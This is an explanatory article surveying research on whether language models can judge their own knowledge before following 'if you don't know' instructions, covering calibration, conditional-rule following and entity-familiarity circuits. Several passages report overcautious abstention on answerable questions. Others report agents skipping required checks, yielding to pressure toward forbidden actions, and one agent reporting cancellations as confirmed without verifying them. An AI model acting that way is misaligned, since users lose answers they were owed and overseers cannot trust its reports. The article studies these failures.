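# "If you don't know": how language models judge their own knowledge before following an instruction

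## What an "if you don't know" instruction asks of a model

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, picking each token by probabilities it learned from a very large body of text. It always has a next token available, so if a user asks for the birthplace of an obscure painter, it can name a town even if it never learned the fact, and the wrong town reads as fluently as the right one. Developers try to reduce such errors with a conditional instruction, placed next to the question or in the system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation). The simplest version is "If you don't know the answer, say 'I don't know'."

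An "if you don't know" instruction is an if-then rule, and following it takes three steps. The model has to recognize that the condition applies to the question, judge whether it lacks the answer, and then act on that judgement by answering or by abstaining (declining to answer). A *knowledge check* is the process in the model that makes the judgement. It can be written out as reasoning, or it can leave no trace in the text.

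### How each step fails

A model can skip checking whether it knows the answer, either by answering as if the instruction were absent or by abstaining regardless. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, gave short factual questions to 12 versions of small open models, along with a rule to answer only above a certain probability of being correct. Adding one line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the required probability from 0.5 to 0.9 then changed average abstention by less than one percentage point. When forced to answer, the same models got between 35% and 61% of the questions right, so they must have abstained on many questions they could have answered. An "I don't know" is therefore weak evidence that the model checked.

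A model can also check whether it knows the answer and get the check wrong. In a *false positive*, it judges that it knows although its answer would be wrong, so it doesn't follow the instruction when it should. In a *false negative*, it judges that it doesn't know although it would have answered correctly. False negatives are easy to produce. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) describes a test on two-way questions where models could also pick "Unknown". When the experimenters removed that option and repeated the questions on which models had picked it, the models got about 66% right, where guessing gives 50%. If they knew some of the answers and guessed the rest, they knew roughly a third of what they had declined to answer. When asked why they had abstained, the models answered in at least 94.6% of cases that the question was objectively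 unanswerable.

Finally, a model can judge its knowledge correctly and still fail to act on that judgment. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, studied problems with a missing premise. After ordinary reinforcement learning on such problems, one Qwen3 model recognised the gap somewhere in its written reasoning in 77.8% of cases but abstained in only 63.6%. Recognising a missing premise is easier than judging one's own knowledge, because the gap is visible in the prompt. Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, found something similar for self-assessment when they had nine models score their chance of success before and after solving a problem. Higher scores went with higher accuracy, but the models did not consistently spend more or less reasoning on the problems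 they had scored low. Psychologists call judging one's own knowledge monitoring, and acting on that judgment control. When Cao and colleagues handed control to an outside program, which used the scores to decide when Claude Sonnet 4.6 should try again, accuracy rose from 48.3% to 56.9%. Extra attempts account for part of that gain but probably not all of it, since four attempts and a step that combined them reached 53.7% without the scores.

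A user who receives a wrong answer cannot tell which of these happened, but the remedies differ. Emphatic wording might help if the model skipped the check, but it does little if the model checked and got the wrong result.

### A condition that the prompt does not settle

"If you don't know" is a *knowledge condition*. Its truth depends on what the model itself knows, so it can hold for one model and fail for another given the same prompt. An instruction such as "if the search finds no label, write 'none'" contains an *observable condition*, which can be settled by looking at the prompt or a tool's output. Anyone with the same text can check whether the model got it right.

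Computer scientists met this divide in the theory of distributed systems, long before language models. Halpern, in *A Note on Knowledge-Based Programs and Specifications*, describes programs with explicit tests for knowledge, such as "if you know that the message arrived, stop sending". By the standard definition, an agent knows a fact if the fact is true in every possible situation in which the agent's local state would be the same as it is now. A program can settle an ordinary test by looking at that local state. *Using Counterfactuals in Knowledge-Based Programming* points out that the local state alone cannot, in general, settle a test for knowledge, because the result depends on which other situations are possible.

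The parallel with language models is loose, but it shows where the problem is. A model that learned a false date can be in as settled a state as one that learned the true date. The difference between them is whether the date matches facts outside the model. An "if you don't know" instruction is meant to guard against misplaced confidence, but it relies on that same confidence to determine when it applies, so it isn't triggered when a model is wrong and has no internal sign of the error.

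Some questions can't be answered by anyone, such as "What is his middle name?" when nothing identifies the person. Declining is a good reply here too, but for a different reason. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) distinguishes uncertainty caused by an ambiguous or incomplete question from uncertainty caused by the model's own limits, and criticizes existing abstention methods for treating them alike. Strictly speaking, "if you don't know" is a condition about the model's knowledge only when the uncertainty comes from the model's own limits.

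### What it means for a model to know something

The instruction leaves "know" undefined, and researchers use the word in several senses. In the simplest, used by the survey *Knowledge Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2024), a model knows a fact if it correctly answers the matching question. But a lucky guess passes this test, and rewording the question can change the result. The second problem is one reason *Defining Knowledge* (2024) questions the usual practice of testing facts with a fill-in-the-blank sentence. It is also unclear whether a model knows that Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami if it does not know that he lives in Miami. Philosophers and computer scientists preferred different definitions when surveyed.

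In a stricter sense, a model knows an answer only if it gives that answer consistently. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, drew ten answers to each trivia question from Llama-2-7b-chat, a small open model, and counted a question as known only if all ten were right. By that standard, the model knew the answers to 45% of the test questions. A lower threshold would have produced a higher figure, and there is no natural place to set the threshold.

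One can also ask whether the model can tell a right answer from a wrong one. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, collect right answers and plausible wrong answers to a question $q$, let $\Omega$ stand for all pairs of one right answer $a$ and one wrong answer $\tilde{a}$, and define knowledge as the share of pairs in which the right one gets the higher score $S$:

$$K_q = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde{a})\in\Omega} \mathbb{1}\left[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde{a})\right]$$

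The score can come from the model's output probabilities or from a small classifier that reads the network's internal activity. Across three open models, the classifier found an average of 40% more knowledge than the output probabilities did. For 9% of the questions, it ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 tries.

Whether a model in that position should say "I don't know" depends on what counts as knowing. It knows the answer in the ranking sense, but not in the sense that matters to the person reading the reply, who can be helped or misled only by an answer the model would actually give. The definitions of false positive and false negative above are therefore based on whether the model's answer would be right.

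### Where confidence comes from

A check that does better than chance needs an estimate of how likely the answer is to be right. This estimate is the model's *confidence*, and there are several ways to obtain it.

The most direct measure of a model's confidence in an answer is the output probability, which is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens, $P(a \mid q) = \prod_i P(a_i \mid q, a_{<i})$. This measure splits the probability between different wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". One can instead show the model its answer, ask whether it is true, and read off the probability of the token "True". Or one can ask the model to state its confidence as a number in its reply, which gives *verbal confidence*. The remaining common method samples many answers to the same question and measures how much they agree, on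 the assumption that a model that knows the answer will give it consistently. This method fails to detect an error that the model repeats every time. It also requires repeated runs, which a model replying once in an ordinary chat does not get.

Much of this goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), which studied models of up to 52 billion parameters at the AI company Anthropic. On lettered multiple-choice questions, the probabilities that the larger models assigned to their answers matched how often they were right. Kadavath and colleagues named two measures that later work still uses. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to a proposed answer being correct. P(IK), for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly. They trained an extra output on the network to estimate it from the question alone.

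"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" reports limits to this self-knowledge. Replacing one of the answer options with "none of the above" hurt both accuracy and calibration. Training a model on trivia to predict P(IK), the probability that it knows the answer, gave it some ability to sort arithmetic and coding problems into solvable and unsolvable, but the probabilities were poorly calibrated. Kadavath and colleagues also note in a footnote that the model might be learning how hard a question is in general, rather than whether it knows the answer. A model that had only learned to decline obscure-sounding questions would look self-aware on many tests. When they compared two models of similar ability with different training data, each was slightly better at predicting its own successes than the other's.

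The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that training on human feedback made GPT-4's answer probabilities less accurate as confidence estimates, and that models mostly overstate their confidence when they put it in words.

### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence can be good in two separate ways. *Calibration* is agreement between confidence and accuracy: of the answers that a model gives at 80% confidence, 80% are correct. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts $N$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence in each bin $B_m$, weighted by the bin's size:

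$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\left|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\right|$$

*Discrimination* is how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. It is commonly measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC depends only on how the answers rank by confidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that a model that inflates all its confidences by the same amount keeps the same AUROC.

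Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, give the example of a model that attaches a confidence of 0.6 to every answer and is right 60% of the time. This model has perfect calibration but no discrimination, so it can only apply an "if you don't know" instruction to every question or to none.

The instruction therefore depends on discrimination. In the studies that Yona and colleagues review, AUROC on realistic factual questions mostly falls between 0.70 and 0.85. A model's average can also hide large differences between subjects. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026), which covers 33 frontier models, includes one whose AUROC is 0.712 overall but 0.889 on applied subjects and 0.485 in natural science. The same system prompt instruction could work tolerably for that model on applied questions but do nothing useful on chemistry questions.

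### A worked example

Suppose a model that must answer all 1,000 questions in a set gets 600 right and 400 wrong. With the "if you don't know" instruction added, its check of its own knowledge returns "known" for 570 of the questions it would get right and 240 of those it would get wrong.

| | Answer would be right | Answer would be wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check returns "known", model answers | 570 | 240 (false positives) | 810 |
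| Check returns "not known", model abstains | 30 (false negatives) | 160 | 190 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

The model abstains on 190 of the 1,000 questions, 160 of which it would have answered wrongly. It answers the other 810, a *coverage* of 81%, and gets 240 of them wrong. Its error rate on the questions it answers is therefore 29.6%, compared with 40% without the instruction. All of the improvement comes from discrimination, meaning that the model abstains more often on questions it would get wrong. If it abstained on 190 questions at random, it would be expected to get 324 of the remaining 810 wrong, and the error rate would stay at 40%.

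This check lets through 60% of the errors. Someone who reviewed only the abstentions would still think it works well, because 84% of them are correct.

If the check is a cut-off on confidence, the 60% of wrong answers that get through are the ones the model was most confident in. The cut-off removes the 160 least confident of the 400 wrong answers, and the other 240 reach the user mixed in with 570 correct answers. Yona and colleagues call errors where the model is genuinely confident "honest mistakes", and argue that only teaching the model more facts will remove them.

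A stricter cut-off catches more errors but also discards more correct answers. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model with an error rate of 25% and an AUROC of 0.71. Reducing its errors to 5% meant discarding 52% of its correct answers. The loss was about 28% at an AUROC of 0.85 and fell below 5% only at 0.95 or higher.

Cheng and colleagues call the four cells knowledge quadrants. In the example, the 570 are known knowns, the 160 known unknowns, the 30 unknown knowns (the model has the answer but declines anyway) and the 240 unknown unknowns. They measured the quadrants for Llama-2-7b-chat with the instruction "if you don't know the answer, only reply with 'I don't know'", which is almost the same as the one that opens this section. Correct answers and correct refusals made up 66.93% of the trivia questions. Fine-tuning the model on examples of what it did and did not know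 raised the total to 74.75%, mostly by making it more cautious. Wrong answers fell to 6% of all questions, but correct answers also fell, from 37% to 29%, and the model now declined to answer another 19% even though it knew the answers.

Frontier models differ widely on the same trade. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 6,000 hard factual questions. Its prompt includes an instruction of this type, telling the model to answer only if confident because abstaining is better than being wrong. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers as a share of all questions the model did not get right. For the invented model it would be 240 out of 430, or 56%. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 version, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score (percentage correct minus percentage wrong) of 46. It therefore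 answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, which is over two thirds of those it did not get right. Gemini 4 Carbon has a hallucination rate of 11% and a net score of 54, or roughly 59% correct and 5% wrong. Carbon gives fewer right answers than Fable and far fewer wrong ones. It is harder to tell whether Carbon's check separates right answers from wrong ones better or just has a stricter cut-off, because these scores do not count how many of the declined questions it would have got right.

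## Following an if-then rule whose condition is in the prompt

To obey "if you don't know", a model has to follow a conditional rule and also judge its own knowledge. It doesn't have to judge its own knowledge when the prompt contains everything needed to check the condition, as in "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat". If a model fails on a rule like this, the failure must come from how it handles the rule.

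Even here, a right answer doesn't show how the model got it. The model might first settle whether the number is greater than 5 and then use the result to choose a word, or it might go straight from the number to the word. To find out which, Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026), in *Test, then Route*, looked inside three small open models, Google's Gemma-3-4B and Gemma-3-12B and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. Each prompt contained the rule, eight worked examples and a new number, and the model had to supply the answer word. The researchers translated the rule into five other languages (Chinese, Hindi, Indonesian, Tamil and Sinhala) but left the answer words in English. Every model got at least 92% of the answers right in every language.

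### Swapping part of one run into another

A language model processes text through a stack of layers (Gemma-3-4B has 34). Each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. In *activation patching*, researchers run the model on one prompt (the donor) and save the activations at a chosen layer. They then run the model on a second prompt, replace its activations at that layer with the saved ones, and let the run continue. If the answer changes, the activations at that layer contained information that the answer depended on. Repeating this at every layer shows which layers contain that information. In their main tests, Thavarasa and Sukumar replaced the activations at the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer.

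A simple version of the experiment gives an ambiguous result. Suppose the model is given a prompt with the number 7, and the donor is the same prompt with a 3. In the donor, the condition is false instead of true, and the answer is "cat" instead of "dog". If the patch flips the answer, the layer might have carried "false", or it might already have carried "cat".

Thavarasa and Sukumar separated the two by adding donors with the reversed rule "if the number is greater than 5, output cat, otherwise dog". The table shows what each of the resulting four prompts should do when patched into a run on the first, with 7 and 3 as example numbers.

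| Donor prompt | Condition | Donor's own answer | Patched answer if the layer carries the truth value | Patched answer if the layer carries the word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard rule, 7 | true | dog | dog | dog |
| Standard rule, 3 | false | cat | cat | cat |
| Reversed rule, 7 | true | cat | dog | cat |
| Reversed rule, 3 | false | dog | cat | dog |

The bottom two rows do the work, because there the truth of the condition and the answer word point in opposite directions.

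### A separate judgement in the middle layers

In Gemma-3-4B, with English prompts, layers 20 to 22 carried whether the condition was true. Patches from the reversed rule with a true condition did not change the answer, while patches from the reversed rule with a false condition flipped it at least 97% of the time. At layer 23 the pattern switched, and the answer followed the donor's word. The model began judging the condition earlier. When the researchers patched the number's position in the prompt, the answer flipped most often around layers 14 and 15 and no longer flipped by layer 20, so by then the model had moved the information to the last token.

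Before running the full tests, the researchers fixed a criterion for calling the judgement separate. At the chosen layer, the donor with the reversed rule and a false condition had to flip the answer at least 60% of the time, and the one with a true condition at most 20%. Of the 18 combinations of model and language, 17 passed. The exception, Qwen3-8B in Tamil, reached 57% against the 60% threshold, but passed at a slightly earlier layer. Across all 18, changing only the truth of the condition flipped the answer 96–100% of the time.

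In Gemma-3-4B, the result held for thresholds other than 5, for conditions that tested whether a number was in a set or a letter was a vowel, and for a rule with three possible outputs. It also held when the answer words were "block" and "allow" or "flag" and "approve". This makes the experiment more relevant to real prompts, which contain rules such as "if the order total exceeds the limit, flag it; otherwise approve."

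### From judgement to action

Thavarasa and Sukumar also looked for the other half of the mechanism, a reusable part that takes the truth value and selects the matching branch. They trained a small set of directions in the activations so that swapping them between runs would switch the answer between "dog" and "cat". This worked on every held-out test item. But when they applied the same directions to a rule with "fox" and "owl", the answer flipped at most 1.3% of the time in any of the three models.

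The directions were tied to particular words. In Gemma-3-4B, directions trained on English prompts still swapped "dog" and "cat" almost perfectly when the rule was in Tamil or Chinese. But directions trained on two word pairs together worked only on those pairs and failed on "fox" and "owl". The probes could have missed a more general mechanism, because they covered at most eight directions at a time and no nonlinear combinations. For now, someone who edits a model's activations to make it choose "refuse" should not expect the edit to work when the prompt says "decline".

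These findings may not extend to the models people use, because the three models tested are small, the task is artificial, and only the companies that own the leading models can patch them. A model can also infer the rule from the eight worked examples, so the experiment doesn't show that it would handle the written rule alone in the same way. The analysis includes only items for which the model answered all four prompts correctly, so it cannot explain failures to follow the rule.

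Some evidence suggests that a model can have the information it needs and still not act on it. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) starts from a question that circulated widely online about whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash. Most frontier models said to walk, overlooking that the car has to be there. The paper argues that a model can represent such a prerequisite internally without using it in the decision, and that changing the prompt does not fix this. These questions leave the prerequisite unstated, so they are harder than a rule spelled out in the prompt.

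### Conditional rules in long prompts

Real system prompts contain many rules, and only some of them apply to any given request. *AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) pairs system prompts from 50 agents (models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as a search engine or a code editor) with user requests. The 707 resulting instructions average 1,723 words and about 12 constraints each. Some are "condition constraints", which apply only if something in the request or in the model's own reply triggers them, such as a rule to include a certain keyword if the output exceeds 100 words.

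The scoring first checks whether a condition constraint was triggered and ignores the constraint if it wasn't. It therefore doesn't penalize a model for following a rule whose condition is false. If an "if you don't know" instruction were scored this way, the scoring would penalize a model for answering when it should have abstained, but never for abstaining when it knew the answer.

All 15 models did worse on condition constraints, satisfying 24% to 42% of them, compared with 46% to 60% of constraints stated plainly. GPT-4o, for instance, satisfied 35% of the condition constraints and 58% of the plain ones. The two groups of constraints differ in content as well as form, so the gap alone doesn't show that the "if" caused the lower scores.

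Qi and colleagues tested this more directly on four of the models. For each conditional constraint a model had failed, they deleted the condition so that the constraint always applied, then reran the prompt. The model complied in over 30% of cases, and they counted these as failures to check the condition correctly. In the rest it failed again, so the condition was not the only obstacle. The 30% figure combines two of the failures described earlier, because a model that misjudged the condition and a model that never considered it would both do better once the condition was deleted. The figure may also be somewhat too high, because deleting the "if" clause makes a constraint more direct and easier to notice, and some failures would probably disappear after any rewording.

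These were models from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones do much better. In *Harness-IF*, Huang, Que and colleagues (2026) gave 12 frontier models coding tasks with 25 to 35 rules each, spread over system prompts, project files, tool descriptions and user messages. The models followed 79.7% of conditional rules, such as running a validation step when a configuration changes, and 76.0% of plain commands and prohibitions. The study did not compare the same rules with and without an "if", and its grading is noisy. A language model helped decide most verdicts, and replacing it with another changed 38% of a small sample. Still, the results suggest that conditional wording is not itself a serious obstacle for current models.

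Huang and colleagues also found that all 12 models did worse on rules labelled as going against their default behaviour, scoring 3.6 to 7.4 percentage points lower than they did overall. An instruction to say "I don't know" is probably one of these rules, since a model without it will usually offer an answer.

Unlike AGENTIF, *ContextAdapt* (2026) counts errors in both directions. It gives models a default rule with a documented professional exception. Models failed to apply the exception when they should have in 3.5% of the relevant responses, and applied it without justification in 1.3%. These low rates suggest that current models can usually tell when a clearly described exception applies.

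Models make more mistakes when an instruction contains many conditions. In *LogicIF*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) turned computer programs into plain-language instructions full of branches and loops, and asked models to carry them out step by step without writing code. GPT-5 followed 85% of the instructions correctly, while most of the 21 models followed fewer than 60%. One of the most common kinds of error was taking the wrong branch or repeating a loop the wrong number of times. Reasoning before answering helped a lot, raising Claude Sonnet 4's score from 44% to 70%.

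LogicIF also shows why a correct final answer is weak evidence that a model followed the rule. The models had to report running counts, such as how many times they had entered a particular "if" branch. On the hardest instructions, GPT-4.1-mini produced the right output 71% of the time but got both the output and the counts right only 42% of the time.

Much of the difficulty of a long prompt comes from having to satisfy several rules at once. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *COMPLEXIF*, tested 14 models on conversations with up to three formatting constraints that a program could check. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, met every constraint in 48.4% of tasks. For most models, the success rate with three constraints was only about a third of the rate with one. Conversation length had no detectable effect between four and ten turns, and models broke early constraints no more often than recent ones,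 so forgetting doesn't seem to be the main problem. *LIFT* (2026) adds that when constraints apply to separate sections of a document, those in other sections only mildly affect frontier models, while smaller models continue to get worse. This work doesn't isolate conditional rules, but it suggests that an "if you don't know" line is more likely to fail in a crowded system prompt than on its own, especially with a small model.

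### Agents that skip a required check

Some observable conditions are not in the prompt at the start, so the agent has to look them up, and it may fail to. *AgentOrca* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) contains 663 tasks built around this situation. For example, an agent for a motor vehicle office must verify that a customer is at least 16 and has passed a knowledge test before it schedules a driving test. A program with the same rules runs alongside the agent and determines the correct decision. To pass, the agent must carry out the required checks and then make that decision, because it could otherwise skip the checks and pass by guessing.

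GPT-4o passed 69% of the tasks, and six other models without extended reasoning passed between 31% and 49%. OpenAI's reasoning model o1, which Li and colleagues ran only on the healthcare tasks, passed 92% of those. The most common error was skipping a step or doing steps in the wrong order. Wrong decisions about whether the rules allowed the action were less common. When a simulated customer kept arguing for a forbidden action, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's pass rate on the healthcare tasks fell from 51% to 26%.

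Most tests of agents score only the final result, so they miss skipped checks that happen to do no harm. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) re-examined runs by GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on τ-bench, a widely used test with simulated airline and retail customers. Between 27% and 78% of the runs scored as successes contained a violation, depending on the model and the type of customer. Violations included breaking procedure, misstating the company's policy and ignoring a customer's stated preference, so the share of runs with a skipped check must be smaller.

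*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) describes one such run, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet cancelled two duplicate flights and told the customer that the cancellations had succeeded, without looking up the bookings again to confirm. The cancellations had gone through, and the run got full marks. The second lookup was a step in a plan that the researchers' auditing tool had written, not an explicit rule in the airline's policy.

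More recent models still have trouble with this. *PolicyGuard* (2026) tests customer service agents that are given the company policy only in the system prompt. The policy requires steps such as verifying a customer's identity before issuing a refund. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 72%. It carried out some requests that it should have blocked and failed to complete others that the policy allowed.

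An auditor can find a skipped lookup by the gap it leaves in the record of tool calls, but a skipped knowledge check may leave no such gap.

### What carries over to "if you don't know"

None of these studies tested a condition about the model's own knowledge, so applying them to "if you don't know" is an inference. The patching experiment provides the most useful evidence for it. When Thavarasa and Sukumar replaced "true" with "false" in the middle layers, the model answered "cat" even though the number 7 was still in its prompt. The later layers had applied the rule correctly to the wrong truth value. If models handle knowledge conditions similarly, a model that wrongly judges that it knows an answer will give one, even though it is following the rule correctly.

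The false premise is also more likely when the condition is about the model's own knowledge, because the prompt contains nothing like the number 7 that the model could use to work out whether the condition is true.

Thavarasa and Sukumar suggest reading the model's judgement from its middle layers before it replies, to catch cases where it acts against that judgement. When the condition is whether the model knows the answer, this could expose a model that answers despite judging that it doesn't know, but it would not help with a model that wrongly judges that it knows.

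The worked example from the previous section shows roughly how much each problem matters. That model would get 400 of 1,000 questions wrong, and its check flags 160 of those along with 30 that it would get right. If it always acts on the check, 29.6% of the answers it gives are wrong. If it acts on only 80% of the flags, roughly the rate at which the models in Harness-IF followed conditional rules, it abstains on 152 questions and gets 272 of the other 848 wrong, an error rate of 32.1%. Perfect rule-following would lower that rate by only 2.5 percentage points, whereas a perfect check, still acted on only 80% of the time, would lower it to 11.8%.

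## How a familiar name can pass for knowledge

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025), a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, gives the best-known account of how a model can wrongly judge that it knows something. In the examples it traces, whether the model tries to answer seems to depend on whether it recognizes the name in the question. A model that recognizes a name usually knows something about the person, but not necessarily what the user asked for.

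The prompts in the study don't contain an "if you don't know" instruction. The model's tendency to decline to answer came from its training, and an instruction would presumably act on top of that tendency.

### A default tendency to decline

The Anthropic researchers describe the model's computation in terms of *features*, which are patterns of activity that each tend to appear with one recognizable thing, such as a sport or a first name. To see which features affect which, they use a method from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, that replaces parts of the model with a more interpretable approximation and traces the computation through it. Because the approximation can miss things, they then strengthen or weaken a feature and check whether the answer changes as expected from the trace.

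When Haiku continues a text, it completes "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". A sentence like this nearly always ends in a sport, so training on ordinary text rewards guessing one. But when a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologizes and replies that it can't find a definitive record of him.

In the trace of that reply, features related to sports push towards naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features pushes harder towards an apology. Features that respond to almost any exchange between a user and the assistant directly activate the "can't answer" group, so declining is the model's default. "Unknown name" features also push towards declining. They too seem to be on by default, because the ordinary pieces of a name are enough to activate them.

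The model has to turn this default off when it knows the answer. Asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, Haiku answers "Basketball", and the "can't answer" features are weak or inactive. Features specific to Jordan activate more general "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features.

When the Anthropic researchers turned up the known-answer features in the Batkin question, the model stopped apologizing and named a seemingly random sport. When they turned the same features down in the Jordan question, it sometimes replied with words like "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". Contrary to their prediction, turning up the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. The interventions also had to be strong compared with the features' normal activity, which the researchers take as a sign that they had found only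 part of the mechanism.

### A well-known researcher and the wrong paper

When a user asks for one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep-learning researcher, Haiku names "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks". The paper is famous, but Karpathy is not one of its authors. When the user asks the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, Haiku replies that it can't confidently name a paper.

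None of the known-answer features from the Jordan question were active for Batson, and turning them up made the model invent an answer. For Karpathy, several were already active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they were suppressing the "can't answer" features. When the researchers turned them down far enough, the model declined. So the model could decline the Karpathy question, but his name was familiar enough to prevent it. Once the model was going to answer, a famous paper from the right field was a reasonable guess.

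An "if you don't know" condition depends on whether the model knows a particular fact, but this circuit relies mostly on whether it recognizes a name. That works well for basic questions, because a model that recognizes an athlete can usually name the sport. It should work badly for details about well-known things, such as a minor character in a famous novel or an obscure option in a popular software library. The Anthropic researchers leave open whether the circuit reflects any deeper awareness of what the model knows or just a plausible guess based on the name. They traced only one such error, in one model, and chose to present cases where their method had worked.

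### The same signal in open models

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found similar features in open models, mainly the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network trained to express a model's activations at one layer as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry is a feature, and researchers can *steer* the model by adding more of a feature to the activations.

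They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata and had the model complete several facts about each. They labeled an entity known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest. Because the labels apply to whole entities, a "known" player can still have a birthplace that the model never learned. The same kind of gap led to Haiku's mistake about Karpathy.

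Some features responded almost only to known entities and others almost only to unknown ones, across all four types. One responded to the film "12 Angry Men", and another responded to the invented title "20 Angry Men". When Ferrando and colleagues steered with the unknown-entity feature on 100 questions about unknown entities, the chat version of the model declined nearly all of them. Removing that feature's direction from the model's weights made it decline far less often. Steering with the known-entity feature reduced refusals only slightly overall, but it made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it declined to discuss without steering. The effects were similar but weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

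The autoencoder was trained on the base model, before any chat training, so the recognition features existed before the model learned to decline. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that chat training linked declining to this existing signal. The signal also affects recall. Steering with the unknown-entity feature made later parts of the model attend less to the name when extracting facts about it, even when the entity was known.

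They also tried something close to an explicit knowledge check, asking the model "Are you sure you know" a given player or film, yes or no. The model leaned towards "yes" even for unknown entities. Steering moved its answers only slightly in the expected direction.

They also searched separately for features that separate right answers from wrong ones, rather than known names from unknown names. The best one had an AUROC of 0.73, near the bottom of the range Yona and colleagues reported for confidence on factual questions. The model therefore contains a signal about whether a particular answer is right, but this one is no better than the signals available from outside the model.

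### Whether the model normally uses it

Steering shows that a feature can change behavior under a strong intervention. Ferrando and colleagues added a vector about twice as large as the activations, and an intervention of that size might trigger processes that ordinary prompts never do.

Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, repeated the experiment on the chat version of Gemma 2 2B and again got a strong effect, with abstention on 400 questions about unknown entities rising from 33% to 79%. When they then set the unknown-entity feature at the last token of the name to a value near the top of its range on real prompts, abstention rose by 1.5 percentage points, within the margin of error. Setting it well beyond that range at the same token raised abstention by 12 points.

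The known-entity feature did no better. The model's accuracy is about 11 percentage points higher when a question uses an entity's common name ("Battlefield Play4Free") than when it uses a rare one ("BFP4F"). Copying all the activations at the name from the common-name prompt into the rare-name prompt recovered nearly the whole gain, but copying only the known-entity feature recovered none of it. Thavarasa and Sukumar's "dog or cat" experiment also copied whole activations from real prompts, so it is better evidence of what a model normally does than steering is.

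The result is stronger evidence against these two features than against the general idea that familiarity matters. Something in the activations at the name clearly made the answers more accurate, and it may be spread over many features. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) provides similar evidence. The 300 features it tested were chosen partly because they correlated with correctness, and switching them off one at a time changed calibration error by an average of only 0.0125 percentage points.

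In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) found that the same Gemma model's activations perfectly separated questions about invented things, such as the capital of "Norlandia", from questions about real ones. But steering the model with the average difference between the two groups made it decline less often and make up more. Boosting a feature that fired on 88% of the invented entities and none of the real ones had no effect on refusals, even at 50 times its usual strength. Features that detect unfamiliar names are evidently easy to find, but only some of them affect whether the model declines.

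Results from a newer model give the familiarity account better support. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, averaged Gemma-4-12B's activations separately over familiar and unfamiliar Polish athletes, then steered the model along the difference. Pushing towards "unfamiliar" raised refusals on well-known athletes from 24% to 100%. Pushing towards "familiar" cut refusals on unknown and invented athletes from 73% to zero, and the model fluently made up biographies instead. Random pushes of the same size produced garbled text rather than refusals. Brzezinka steered throughout the reply and tested on the same athletes that defined the direction, so these results again show that familiarity can affect refusals, but don't settle how it affects them on an ordinary prompt.

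### Errors that look like recall

If familiarity can pass for knowledge, then some errors about well-known subjects should look like correct recall inside the model. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 12,293 fill-in-the-blank facts. In the paper's example, a model strongly associates Barack Obama with Chicago, so it wrongly answers "Chicago" when asked where he was born.

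For each wrong answer, the researchers blocked the model's attention to the subject's name and measured how much its predictions changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they classed the error as "associated", meaning that it came from something the model had learned about the subject. They called the remaining errors "unassociated".

In Llama-3-8B, detectors based on internal states or confidence separated unassociated errors from correct answers well, with AUROCs of about 0.86 to 0.93. For associated errors, the range was 0.48 to 0.69, and the lower end is no better than chance. Fine-tuning also worked less well on associated errors. A model fine-tuned to decline unassociated errors did so 82% of the time, but one fine-tuned to decline associated errors did so only 33% of the time.

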